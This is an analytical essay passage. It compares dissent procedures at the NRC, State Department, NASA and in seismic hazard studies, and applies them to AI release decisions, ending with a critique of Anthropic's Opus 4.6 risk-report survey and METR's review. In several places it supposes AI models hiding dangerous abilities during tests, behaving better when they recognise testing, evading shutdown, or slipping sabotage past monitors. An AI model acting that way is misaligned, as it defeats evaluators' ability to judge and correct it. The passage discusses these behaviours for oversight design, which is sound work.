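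Screening objections by how much they matter seems a sensible way to limit noise, but the filer may be objecting to the method used to rate them. At Grand Gulf, the filer objected to the computer model behind a low rating. If screeners had used the same model to decide how much the objection mattered, they would probably have rated it low and closed it before any panel examined it.

*Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025) reports on a closed workshop where a former NRC commissioner remarked that "Risk is in the eye of the beholder." The participants still favored matching the effort spent on a dissent to its significance. Most of the positions they had held were in senior management or on the Commission, so they had more experience answering dissents than filing them.

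Staff can also dissent from the screening criteria themselves. NRC inspectors use "more than minor" criteria to decide which problems at a plant deserve a formal finding. A staff paper to the commissioners about changing the inspection program mentions a non-concurrence on this screening. The Commission approved revised criteria in spring 2026, which should make screening less subjective and produce fewer findings of very low significance, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

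The NRC at least has a scale of significance to argue about. It has risk models of individual plants and decades of practice in rating inspection findings, about 99% of which are rated very low. If it is unclear whether a plant has broken a requirement, inspectors can even drop the issue without settling what the requirement means, as long as its significance is very low.

AI companies have no comparable scale for many hazards, but they could screen objections by asking whether someone has already answered the objection, how bad it would be if the objector were right, and how long it would take to check. Suppose a researcher says that a model is hiding dangerous abilities and that two days of extra tests would show it. Managers can see that the tests are worth running without agreeing on how likely the researcher is to be right. They need to ask all three questions, because if they screened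 for severity alone, anyone could get an objection through by imagining a bad enough disaster.

### Faster answers and no appeals

The NRC has also cut its deadlines. Non-concurrences used to take 59 business days on average, and the agency aimed to decide differing professional opinions in 135. In July 2025 it planned to reduce these to 20 and 30. Nuclear News reported that by March 2026 the targets were 11 to 15 business days for a non-concurrence and 11 to 21 for a differing professional opinion. Reviewers will work on a dissent full time instead of fitting it around their usual duties. Two trial non-concurrences took an average of 7.5 days.

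Fast answers make it much harder for anyone to block a decision by delay, but they may also make reviewers less accurate. Under the NRC's 2023 directive, a panel had 75 business days just to write its report. Ma's panel also hired two outside experts, which would be difficult in 21 days. Mike King, who heads the agency's staff, says the reviews will be as thorough as before. The two trials show that reviewers can meet the targets, but not whether their answers were right. In the invented agency, a fall from 90% to 65% accuracy would let through about three additional seriously flawed decisions each year.

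According to the report to Congress, the new process also eliminates appeals. Filers appealed 25 of the 63 differing professional opinions, and only one appeal changed the outcome. The NRC concluded that appeals were not worth the resources.

That conclusion is less secure than it sounds. In the invented agency, even the good panel wrongly rejects about one of the 45 objections it turns down each year, so a perfect appeal process would reverse fewer than 3% of those rejections. One reversal in 25 is roughly what to expect if the original panels were good and the appeals worked, but also if senior officials almost always back their subordinates. Counting reversals also misses some of the benefits of appeals. Ma lost his appeal, but it still led to three further checks.

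### A channel that owes only a reply

The US State Department's Dissent Channel comes close to a test of dissent without a technical standard. The department created it in 1971, during the Vietnam War, so that diplomats could challenge foreign policy without going through their superiors. Foreign policy has no design code for deciding when to bomb a country or evacuate an embassy. Under the department's published rules, the Policy Planning Staff, an internal advisory office, acknowledges a message within two working days and normally sends a substantive reply within 30 to 60. The rules forbid reprisals, but they do not provide for an independent panel or require the official whose policy is under attack to defend it.

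The State Department's Dissent Channel does not give diplomats a veto. In 2016, 51 diplomats used it to urge military strikes against the Syrian government, and President Obama's policy did not change. In January 2017, about 1,000 people signed a message opposing President Trump's restrictions on travel from seven countries. The White House press secretary responded that they should "either get with the program or they can go." Gathering signatures is closer to voting or bargaining than to adjudication, but when there is no panel to persuade, it may be the only way for dissenters to get attention.

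On July 13, 2021, 23 officials at the US embassy in Kabul used the channel to warn that Afghanistan's government could collapse soon after American troops left at the end of August, and urged the State Department to speed up evacuations. Kabul fell on August 15. Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, later testified that he had read the message and replied, and that some of what it recommended was already under way. The warning reached the right person quickly, which the Thiokol engineers' objection in 1986 did not. But without a review of the warning's evidence, it is hard to know whether the department gave it the weight it deserved.

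These examples give the fourth premise some support, because dissent without a standard or a reviewer has mostly not changed policy. But the Dissent Channel also lacks nearly everything else an NRC filer gets, including a panel, a report and a decision from someone with authority over the issue. Many of the disputes are also about values, so two diplomats could agree on what a missile strike would do and still disagree about whether to order it.

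### Blocking, suspending and delaying

People often use "veto" for three different powers. A power to block lets someone stop a decision for as long as they disagree. A power to suspend lets them stop it immediately, but someone else can restart it. A power to delay lets them hold it up until a procedure has finished.

The United Steelworkers' *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (2022) comes close to asking for a power to block. The union defines stop-work authority as the right to halt unsafe work until the workers, the union and management are all satisfied that someone has investigated and dealt with the hazard. Each of the three parties therefore has a veto if it can withhold its agreement indefinitely. The main US workplace safety law does not grant this right, although many employers have some version of it.

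Anyone on a NASA team can raise an objection, but very few people can halt a project with one. According to the training slides for NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* (2007), a project manager can "proceed at risk" while a dissent is still moving up the hierarchy, as long as the next level of management knows. Only the agency's safety chief, or someone acting for the chief, can suspend work on safety grounds, and only in an extreme case where the risk to people, property or the mission is unacceptable.

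At the NRC, whether dissent becomes noise or a veto depends on when it is filed. A non-concurrence normally delays a document until the agency has evaluated it. The agency's 2020 directive set no fixed time limit and told managers not to hold filers responsible for the delay. A differing professional opinion is filed after the decision, which stays in force during the review. Builders poured the first concrete for Vogtle's AP1000s in March 2013, while a panel was still considering Ma's objection to the design.

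Delay can still amount to a veto if nobody is willing to end it. Some participants in the workshop that Lutz and Cole describe complained that dissents languish because managers "aren't technical enough to quash staff." The fourth premise predicts this mechanism, in which managers who cannot refute an objection let it drag on. But the agency in question already had many technical standards, and a standard doesn't help a manager who doesn't understand it well enough to use it.

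### When workers can stop the job

Stop-work authority lets even workers with no rank suspend work. *Stop Work Authority*, from the American oil industry's trade association, API, tells workers to stop if they think conditions or behavior are unsafe, without requiring them to identify a broken rule. If protected dissent without a standard naturally led to vetoes, work on oil rigs and in refineries should be stopping constantly.

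In *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021) observed workers at a water utility. Decisions to stop were common, but they were mostly about how to do the job, not last-minute attempts to prevent an accident. Written procedures rarely led anyone to stop. In a related study, MacGregor, Provan and Rae found that stopping depends on more than a worker's willingness, and that formal authority needs support from technical and social conditions.

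Underuse seems to be a bigger worry than overuse. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority*, a magazine article for safety professionals, mentions a survey in which many employees feared retaliation for stopping work. A speaker at a National Academies workshop on offshore safety described the opposite problem, saying that workers lack confidence in their technical knowledge and so tend to stop and call the office when they notice a problem. The speaker recommended better training rather than reducing workers' authority.

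The *Deepwater Horizon* disaster shows how little the authority to stop work may achieve by itself. Workers on the drilling rig had that authority on April 20, 2010, the day a blowout killed 11 of them. That evening, a test of whether the well was sealed gave a worrying pressure reading. People on the rig argued about it, then accepted an explanation that turned out to be wrong. The national commission that investigated the disaster found that neither government regulations nor written industry protocols contained a standard procedure for running or interpreting the test. This is good evidence for codified standards, since a written pass mark might have kept the doubters from dropping their doubts.

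US regulators responded in part with offshore rules that, since 2013, have required operators to let anyone stop work that creates an imminent risk of serious harm. The operator must also name one person on the facility with "ultimate work authority". Work can resume when that person determines that the danger doesn't exist or has passed, and the operator must record the decision in writing. Even a new employee can therefore stop a job, but can't keep it stopped after that determination. The rule defines the danger only in general terms and relies on the named person to judge each case.

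Letting people halt work until their concern is resolved works best when someone can quickly inspect the problem. A supervisor can inspect a leaking valve in minutes, but finding out whether an AI model has hidden goals might take months. A company that let any researcher suspend a release until that question was resolved would give every researcher a veto.

### Preventing both failures without a standard

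So the lack of a standard doesn't by itself turn protected dissent into noise or vetoes. Several features of a dissent process make one or the other less likely, but each has a drawback.

Filing should take some effort. NASA tells staff in its slides that "A Dissenting Opinion is a big deal!", and the NRC makes filers set out their case in detail. Suppose that work deterred half of the mistaken objections in the invented agency but only a tenth of the correct ones. About 31% of the remaining objections would be right before anyone reviewed them, which is as good as the weaker panel achieves. Fear of retaliation also deters people, but there is no reason to expect that it mostly deters those who are wrong. If fear halved both kinds of objection, 80% of the rest would still be mistaken, and the agency would lose six correct warnings a year. Companies should therefore require filers to make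 a detailed case and protect them from retaliation.

Limits on reopening settled issues prevent staff from vetoing a decision by repeating an objection. The NRC, whose staff once filed eight non-concurrences over one standard license change, now checks whether it has already addressed an issue before it starts a review. Such limits could make a wrong answer permanent, so filers need a way to reopen an issue when they have significant new information. AI companies would have to decide what counts as new. If every model release counted, staff could repeat the same objection every few months, but if none did, an answer about a weak model could block objections to a much stronger one.

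Deadlines help keep dissent from becoming either noise or a veto, provided the rules specify what happens when one passes. Managers can ignore the dissenter and wait if the decision can go ahead without an answer, and the dissenter's side can stall a decision that stays on hold with no deadline. The NRC's current arrangement for non-concurrences is a reasonable compromise because a document is normally held only until managers answer the objection. A company could use a longer deadline for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as publishing a model's weights.

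Whether protected dissent becomes noise or a veto depends mostly on who decides. A single official who can overrule the objection prevents a veto, as Michael Griffin did when he launched STS-121 over two "no-go" votes. Requiring that official to give signed reasons makes it harder to treat the objection as noise, although the reasons can still be bad. It also matters who advises the official. In a case the NRC's inspector general described in 2000, a second, more independent panel reversed the first after the agency changed the reviewers, without any new standard.

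## Structured expert judgement in place of a standard

If a change of reviewers can reverse a decision, the losing side can always blame the reviewers. Several fields have tried to address this by setting in advance how experts will examine a question that no standard can settle. Earthquake engineers have the most developed method, which they wrote after two groups studied the same nuclear plants at about the same time and got very different answers.

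### Livermore, EPRI and Expert 5

Large earthquakes are rare east of the Rocky Mountains, so scientists have little data on them. In 1982, the US Geological Survey suggested that the NRC assess how likely they were along the eastern seaboard. The NRC paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to study 69 plant sites and recommended that the industry do its own study. The utility-funded Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) studied 56 of the sites. According to Sobel, in *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (1994), Livermore used 11 experts on where and how often earthquakes happen and five on how shaking weakens with distance. EPRI gave the first subject to six teams.

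Both groups calculated the annual chance that the ground at each site would shake harder than a given amount. Because the experts disagreed, each site had a range of answers, which analysts summarized with a mean and a median. *Imperfect science* (Hanks 1997) reports that the two groups' medians generally agreed, but their means differed by a factor of 100 or more at several sites.

At some sites, much of the gap came from Expert 5, one of Livermore's five ground-motion experts. Risk Engineering, Inc.'s *Seismic Hazard Evaluation for the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant* (1991) gives results for a uranium plant in Kentucky with and without this expert. The figures below are for shaking on rock with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being exceeded each year, using the median estimate of that chance. Acceleration is in multiples of gravity, and the last column is the peak velocity of a simple structure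 that sways once a second.

| Analysis | Ground acceleration | Velocity of swaying structure |
|---|---|---|
| EPRI | 0.21 g | 6.6 cm/s |
| Livermore without Expert 5 | 0.25 g | 14 cm/s |
| Livermore with Expert 5 | 0.31 g | 21 cm/s |
| Later analysis with long fault ruptures | 0.31 g | 25 cm/s |

Leaving out Expert 5 removes 60% of the gap in acceleration and about half of the gap in velocity. The Department of Energy (DOE), which was responsible for the Paducah plant, decided to use the medians from both studies and drop Expert 5's model. DOE's *Seismic Hazard Position* (1992) notes that Expert 5 had changed the model by then.

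The last row of the table shows why agreement should not be treated as accuracy. Both studies had modeled each earthquake as a single point, but a large one in the nearby New Madrid zone would break a long stretch of fault. Risk Engineering corrected this and treated the result as definitive. The corrected acceleration matched Livermore's figure with Expert 5 included, though for an unrelated reason. Dropping Expert 5 therefore brought the two studies' original results closer together but moved Livermore's figure further from the corrected one.

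Expert 5 was not the only problem. DOE describes a Livermore expert whose estimates of the time between earthquakes above magnitude 5 near Charleston, South Carolina, ranged from 20 days to 2,290 years. Livermore's questions had encouraged ranges like this. Seismologists usually assume that the number of earthquakes N at or above magnitude m follows

log N = a − bm

and Livermore had asked for separate ranges for a and b. If a stays fixed, an uncertainty of 0.2 in b changes N by a factor of 10^(0.2m), which is about 6 at magnitude 4 and 25 at magnitude 7. A modest doubt about the slope therefore becomes an enormous doubt about the large earthquakes that matter most.

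In 1992, Livermore interviewed the experts instead of sending questionnaires, showed them the historical record, and asked directly how many earthquakes they expected at two magnitudes. Their preferred values barely changed, but every expert's range became much narrower. Sobel reports that the new answers, together with new ground-motion estimates, cut the mean chance of shaking above 0.2 g by a factor of 5 to 30. So much of the apparent scientific disagreement had come from how Livermore asked the questions.

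### How one expert can dominate a mean

Suppose five experts estimate the yearly chance that an earthquake will exceed a plant's design limit. Four say 1, 2, 3 and 4 in 100,000, and the fifth says 100 in 100,000. The mean is 110 / 5 = 22 in 100,000, and the fifth estimate accounts for 91% of it. The median is 3 in 100,000. Without the fifth estimate, both would be 2.5 in 100,000.

The median can understate risk. If there really is a one in five chance that the fifth expert is right, the plant's overall risk is 22 in 100,000, but the median is only 3. It would still be 3 if the fifth expert said 1,000 in 100,000, or had photographic evidence of the fault. A lone dissenter can dominate a mean but has almost no effect on a median, and neither method takes into account whether the dissenter has good reasons.

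This matters for ordinary dissent too. The inspector who feared hydrogen cracking in a pressure vessel put the chance of rupture at 1 in 100 a year, and colleagues put it at 1 in a million. The owner had to pay for a lining if the chance was above about 1 in 4,000. If a panel averages the two estimates, the inspector's view prevails once it has a weight of about 1 in 40, because 1/40 × 1/100 = 1/4,000. The panel then has to decide only whether the view deserves more weight than that, not who is right. But an inspector who had said 1 in 10 would have needed a weight of only 1 in 400, so a panel that averages estimates without examining them lets whoever gives the highest estimate decide the outcome.

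### The SSHAC procedure

The NRC, DOE and EPRI asked a seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to find a better method for probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA). After four years, the committee published *Recommendations for PSHA* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997). It concluded that many of the worst pitfalls in earlier studies were procedural, not scientific.

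Their main change was to separate three jobs that earlier studies had mixed up. A proponent argues for a particular model. An evaluator weighs all the models, including any the evaluator invented. An integrator combines the evaluations into a single probability distribution and takes responsibility for it. The same scientist can do more than one job, but everyone must know which one the scientist is doing at the time.

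The committee also stopped trying to get experts to agree about earthquakes. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1998) explain in *Use of Technical Expert Panels* that they instead wanted experts to agree that a distribution fairly represents what the informed scientific community thinks, which is easier. Two seismologists who reject each other's models may still agree that about a third of their colleagues accept each model.

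This gave the committee a way to handle outliers. An earlier study included an expert who was certain that earthquakes throughout the northeastern United States would reach the top of the intensity scale. Equal weighting on a panel of five gives that view 20% of the total weight. But if the panel agrees that only one in a hundred specialists would hold it, the integrator can give it 1%. In the five-expert example above, that would reduce the mean from 22 in 100,000 to about 3.5.

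The committee defined four levels of study. At level 1, a small team mostly reviews existing work, and level 2 involves more consultation with outside specialists. A level 3 team holds formal workshops where it questions proponents in person. At level 4, several experts each make their own evaluation, and a facilitator helps integrate them. Higher levels cost more but are more likely to cover the range of reasonable views.

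NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) describes the main steps at level 3. The team gathers the data and holds a first workshop to identify the issues that affect the answer most. At a second workshop, proponents of competing models defend them against questions. The team then builds a preliminary model, giving each defensible alternative a weight, and presents it at a third workshop, where calculations show which choices affect the result. A separate panel of peer reviewers follows the whole project, so it can object while changes are still possible. The study isn't complete until these reviewers send a letter confirming that the team considered the relevant evidence and justified its choices.

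The aim of these studies has also changed. In the 1990s, the committee wanted to represent the views of the scientific community, so an idea with one supporter would get very little weight. Since 2012, the NRC's guidance has instead been for teams to represent the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The center is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range is its limits. Someone with a good argument and no allies has a better chance under this rule. But the team decides what is defensible, and it must leave out anything it finds not credible rather than give it a token weight to seem inclusive.

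### What SSHAC leaves open

A SSHAC study produces a distribution of hazard estimates, but it doesn't determine which model of earthquakes is true or how much risk to allow at a plant. Michael Peck, the NRC inspector who dissented over Diablo Canyon, argued that the plant might not meet its license given new information about nearby faults. A SSHAC study could estimate how hard those faults would shake the plant, but the NRC would still have to decide what the license required and whether the reactors could keep running in the meantime.

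The NRC admits that no quantitative test can prove that a study has captured the right range, and adds that a study would be unnecessary if such a test existed. Confidence therefore has to come from the procedure and the peer reviewers. This is a weakness because experts who follow every step can still share a mistake, as both groups did when they modeled New Madrid earthquakes as points.

A careful procedure does not guarantee a stable answer either. When Livermore compared a trial of the SSHAC method with its own 1993 estimates for the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee, the mean chances of very strong shaking differed by a factor of about 6. The difference fell to a factor of about 2 when both used the same ground-motion model, according to *Comparison of the PSHA results of the 1993-EUS-Update and the 1998-TIP studies*. Estimates also go out of date. NRC's *Issue 199* reports that newer models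 raised the estimated hazard at some places in the central and eastern United States, including some near existing plants.

Some of the strongest criticism came from Switzerland, where nuclear plant owners paid for a level 4 study that found much higher hazards than earlier work. Jens-Uwe Klügel, who worked at one of the plants, argued in *Engineering Geology* in 2005 that the method had inflated the hazard by piling up experts' uncertainties without testing the results against observed earthquakes. His employer had an interest in a lower hazard estimate, but the Livermore interviews show that this kind of inflation can happen.

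In its 2012 guidance, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission urges peer reviewers to write consensus reports and make every effort to avoid ending with a "minority view". A consensus helps a plant owner who needs a clear answer, but the peer reviewers are the main check on the team, and a regulator should hear from any reviewer who thinks the team has missed something. An organization that borrows the method should let reviewers publish separate opinions.

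### The science court

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed in *Science* an "institution for scientific judgment" that would decide who was right in a dispute. In 1976 a presidential advisory task force he led designed a trial version, which became known as the science court. Each side would list its factual claims, and the other side would accept or challenge each one. A panel of scientists from neighboring fields, with no stake in the outcome, would hear arguments about the claims still in dispute, and advocates would cross-examine each other's experts. The judges would publish their conclusions about the facts without recommending a policy.

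A science court therefore decides factual questions and leaves officials to decide what to do. Critics doubted that anyone could separate the two so neatly. The sociologist Dorothy Nelkin argued that many technical disputes are really about values, and the physicist Barry Casper worried that an official verdict on the facts would distract from the political choices. Others disliked the courtroom format because advocates who are trying to win may hide the weak points in their own evidence.

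In 1977, Minnesota's governor, Rudy Perpich, offered a science court to farmers fighting a high-voltage power line, but the parties could not agree on terms. Many of the farmers cared less about the line's health effects than about whether anyone needed it and why it had to cross their land, and judges limited to scientific facts could not have ruled on those questions.

In 1980, the Food and Drug Administration asked three outside scientists to hear a dispute over aspartame, an artificial sweetener. They rejected the claim that it would cause brain damage, but they weren't satisfied that it did not cause brain tumors in rats, and they recommended against approving it without more research. The following year, the agency's commissioner, Arthur Hull Hayes, interpreted the same rat studies differently and approved aspartame.

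The hearing usefully narrowed the dispute from several alleged dangers to one set of rat studies, but it could not make the evidence conclusive. The scientists and Hayes both had to judge whether the manufacturer had met its burden of proof, and Hayes had the authority to decide. Kantrowitz's critics had a point about values here, since deciding how much doubt about tumors is tolerable is more than a scientific judgment. Still, the three scientists had published their reasons, so anyone could see which part of their advice Hayes rejected.

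### Dissent in an intelligence estimate

US intelligence agencies often have to describe a danger before they can agree on it. In National Intelligence Estimates, their most authoritative reports, an agency can record its disagreement next to the majority's view. This takes little time and keeps a minority view from being lost in a compromise. But it doesn't settle who is right, so readers have to notice the dissent and weigh it properly.

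In 2002, US intelligence agencies disagreed about why Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminum tubes. The CIA and most other agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, whose laboratories employed the government's leading centrifuge experts, thought they probably were not. Those experts pointed out that the tubes matched ones Iraq had used in artillery rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with them about the tubes, but it also doubted that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons program. The Energy Department accepted on other grounds that Iraq had restarted it.

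The October 2002 estimate, which the agencies wrote in about three weeks, included both dissents. The unclassified public version replaced them with a statement that "some" specialists believed the tubes were for conventional weapons. Readers couldn't tell that "some" included the people who knew the most about centrifuges. *The Washington Post* later reported that no more than six senators had read beyond the summary of the classified version before Congress voted to authorize war.

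The dissenters were right. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that the information available to the agencies pointed to rockets, and inspectors in Iraq after the invasion found no sign of a revived centrifuge program.

Better procedure might well have helped, because this dispute was about the size, strength and finish of metal tubes. Engineers with no stake in either agency's position could have compared the tubes with rocket parts and known centrifuge designs. A SSHAC-style evaluator would also have had to explain why the centrifuge specialists' view deserved less weight than the majority's. The estimate only had to report what most agencies believed, and each agency counted equally, even though their expertise differed greatly.

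### Agreeing on a test in advance

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and say beforehand what each expects it to show. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the idea after tiring of exchanges in which scholars attacked each other's papers and nobody changed their mind.

Adversarial collaboration can work well when both sides have part of the answer. Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton had found that day-to-day happiness stops rising with income above about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth found that it keeps rising. In 2023, Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalyzed the data with Barbara Mellers, who acted as a neutral third party. They found that happiness keeps rising with income for most people but levels off for the unhappiest fifth or so.

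In a larger collaboration on consciousness, supporters of two leading theories agreed on predictions and had independent laboratories test them on 256 people. The results, published in *Nature* in 2025, contradicted important predictions of both theories, but neither side abandoned its theory. Agreeing on a test doesn't oblige anyone to accept what it implies, because supporters can usually keep their theory by changing one of their other assumptions.

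The Forecasting Research Institute used this approach with the worried experts and the skeptics in its 2024 study of AI risk. One of the best questions from the study was whether independent evaluators would conclude by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

The two sides stayed far apart on the risk by 2100, but they agreed much more about the distant future. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon things would go wrong and how bad they would be, not whether AI could be very dangerous. This is useful to know, but it would not help a company decide whether to release a model next month.

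A company can usually decide what to do even when its staff disagree about the future. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is hiding dangerous abilities, and the release manager thinks it is 2%. Company policy is to delay a release if the chance is above 15%. They agree to retrain a copy of the model on a few correct answers and see whether its score jumps. Both accept that the score would jump 70% of the time if the model is hiding dangerous abilities and 5% of the time if it isn't.

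| Result | Researcher's new estimate | Manager's new estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score jumps | 86% | 22% | Both would delay |
| Score doesn't jump | 12% | 0.6% | Both would release |

After either result, they still disagree by a wide margin but now agree on what to do. The weak point is the 70%, because the test can't reassure the researcher if they think a deceptive enough model would also hide its abilities during retraining.

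### Whether this would work for AI

Earthquake experts who distrust each other's models still share about 300 years of historical records for the eastern United States, several decades of instrument readings, and the same physics of waves in rock. They also agree that they are estimating how often the ground will shake harder than a given amount. AI experts have no catalog of past takeovers and no agreed unit for misalignment. A SSHAC team asked for the chance of an AI catastrophe might spend two years on workshops and report only the already known range of 0.12% to 20%.

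Unlike an earthquake fault, an AI model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave better as a result. SSHAC teams must document their work well enough for an outsider to reproduce it, while AI companies keep much of their evidence secret. Earthquake hazards also change slowly enough for a study to remain useful for years.

The best reply is that SSHAC's founders also started with wide disagreement and limited knowledge. A range from 0.12% to 20% is a factor of about 170, and the Livermore and EPRI means differed by a factor of 100 or more at some sites. Budnitz and colleagues wrote that in parts of the country scientists did not yet understand even the sources of large earthquakes. The procedure was useful because it showed how much of the disagreement came from badly worded questions, confused roles and one expert's model. Nobody knows how much of the disagreement about AI has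 similar causes. The long discussions about AI risk suggest that much of it does not, at least for the chance of extinction.

AI companies could get more from the method by asking narrower questions. METR's estimates of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis, and the company's threshold was 2. SSHAC was designed for cases like this, where the same data support a range of defensible interpretations. Evaluators could hear the case for each analysis, weigh the evidence, and report, say, a 40% chance that the true figure was above 2. If Anthropic had already decided to treat a 25% chance as crossing the threshold, a dissenter could hold it to that rule. The same approach could be used to estimate how often a monitoring system misses planted sabotage, or how much a model helps novices in a laboratory.

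Structured expert judgement is slow, but earthquake engineers have a partial solution. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommends that plant owners pool their money for a single regional study, which each owner then adjusts for its own site. AI companies could jointly fund studies of questions that affect them all, such as how well a type of test detects hidden abilities, and use a small team to update the answer for each new model. The companies would have to share evidence with the evaluators, including evidence they would rather keep from competitors.

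When the question is whether a model has hidden goals, even good evaluators may end up with a range too wide to decide whether to release it. The company would then still need a burden of proof. But the evaluation would help the dissenter, because a manager could no longer dismiss the objection as one person's eccentric opinion if independent evaluators had put it within the defensible range.

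## Reviewing the safety argument: the Claude Opus 4.6 case

Seismic evaluators have to estimate a hazard themselves. Reviewers of an AI system can instead ask for a safety case, which is the developer's written explanation of why it thinks the system is safe, and look for flaws in the reasoning. The dispute is then about whether the argument supports its conclusion, and people can sometimes settle that while still disagreeing about the hazard.

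### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case has a main claim, which the writer breaks down into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence, such as a test result. A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of this structure.

Suppose a building's owner claims that an elevator can safely carry ten people, or about 800 kg, because it lifted 1,000 kg in a test. One reviewer finds that the test scale reads 30% too high, so the real load was about 770 kg. Another points out that the elevator makes 200 trips a day, and that a single lift shows little about how the cable will wear. A third looks up the shaft and sees that half the cable's strands have snapped.

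Only the broken strands show that the elevator is dangerous. The faulty scale undermines the evidence, and the point about wear undermines the step from evidence to claim. But the owner has to resolve all of these defeaters before the argument works.

This makes a dissenter's job much easier, because they can show that the argument fails without showing that the system is unsafe. On the night before the *Challenger* launch, Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the boosters would fail. If NASA had required a safety case for a cold launch, the engineers would only have had to point out that nobody had evidence of the seals working at 30°F.

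The drawback is that a determined reviewer can always think of another defeater. Unless someone decides which defeaters matter, any reviewer will be able to block a safety case.

### What Anthropic argued

Anthropic calls its own documents risk reports. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that they avoided the term "safety case" because it might imply that the company had reached a level of risk fixed in advance, when they were only describing the existing level. Reviewers can therefore check whether the risk is as low as Anthropic thinks, but they have no written limit to compare it with. In other respects, a risk report works much like a safety case.

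In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic claimed that its models posed a "very low" risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It focused on Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model, which it had released that month. The argument had roughly four steps:

1. Opus 4.6 cannot replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
2. It is therefore not close to fully automating AI research.
3. AI research is a good early indicator for other fields, so the model is not close to automating those either.
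4. The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is therefore very low.

Anthropic had numerical tests for the first step, but the model had exceeded the thresholds on most of them. On one internal set of research tasks, a score below 0.6 was meant to show that a model lacked the ability of an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes another result from the system card, the technical document that Anthropic published with the model. With a new set of supporting tools, Opus 4.6 made a piece of code run 427 times faster, exceeding the threshold of 300 times, which Anthropic equated with 40 hours of expert work.

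These scores did not show that Opus 4.6 could do a researcher's job. The designer of the research tasks had chosen the 0.6 threshold by judgment, and a score above it meant only that the test could no longer be used to rule out that ability. Anthropic had written its standard in advance, but it stopped being useful once it was unclear whether the model had the ability.

Instead, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether Opus 4.6, with three months of modest improvements to its tools, could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher. At first, 11 people thought this was unlikely, three thought it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

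Anthropic contacted the five who had given the higher answers because several of them had given other answers that were inconsistent with those, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic concluded that each of the five had either been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported that "none of the participants" believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

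Anthropic had also made the answer matter less. Under the policy in force when it released Opus 4.6, a model that could replace an entry-level researcher needed stronger security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written argument that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. Anthropic had promised to write that argument for every model more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments" of ability. This is a good way to handle a threshold that nobody can measure well. But the claim that automated research posed a very low risk still depended on the survey.

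### What 16 answers of "under 50%" can establish

The lowest option on the survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 45%. If all 16 people had thought the chance was 45%, Anthropic could have reported the same result.

The number of people doesn't make the chance smaller either. All 16 answers are about the same model, so multiplying 50% by itself 16 times to get 1 in 65,536 would be wrong. If 16 forecasters each say there is a 40% chance of rain tomorrow, the chance of rain is still about 40%.

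The survey respondents thought the model would probably fall short, but their answers are weaker evidence of what their colleagues thought. Even if Anthropic had picked the participants at random, 15 clear answers of "under 50%" would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 18% of staff thinking the opposite. Anthropic instead chose participants from a range of roles, which makes the sample more varied but not random.

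How reassuring the survey is depends on how likely staff would be to miss the ability if the model had it. Suppose a reviewer initially puts the chance that Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher at 20%. If it could, people who had only just started using it might easily underestimate it, so the reviewer puts the chance of getting only low answers at 40%. If it couldn't, that chance is 95%. The survey then lowers the reviewer's estimate from 20% to about 10%. This is useful evidence, but a 10% chance is hard to describe as ruling out that ability.

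Mowshowitz makes a similar argument. He doubts that the first model to cross the threshold would get many answers above 50%, and thinks that even a 10% chance that a model has crossed it should trigger the stricter rules.

### METR's objections

In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR examined Anthropic's argument and recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or letting people enter any percentage.

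A finer scale would help only if staff can judge such small chances, and METR doubted that they can. In a trial METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 19% slower. A similar error would lead staff to overrate Opus 4.6, which would favor Anthropic's conclusion. But METR was especially skeptical that people can judge how much a model they have barely used would improve with better tools.

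The survey's wording might also have encouraged low answers. Its title named the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule in or out, and the table with the most important question was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

Anthropic's follow-up had a similar problem because it contacted only people whose answers implied a higher risk. Follow-up of this kind can only reduce the number of staff counted as worried. If two of the other 11 had also misread the question, and really thought the model was close to replacing a researcher, nobody would have found out. Anthropic could have avoided this by contacting all 16.

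Mowshowitz wondered whether the five had in effect been reminded how important it was not to say yes. METR received only summaries of the conversations and saw no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

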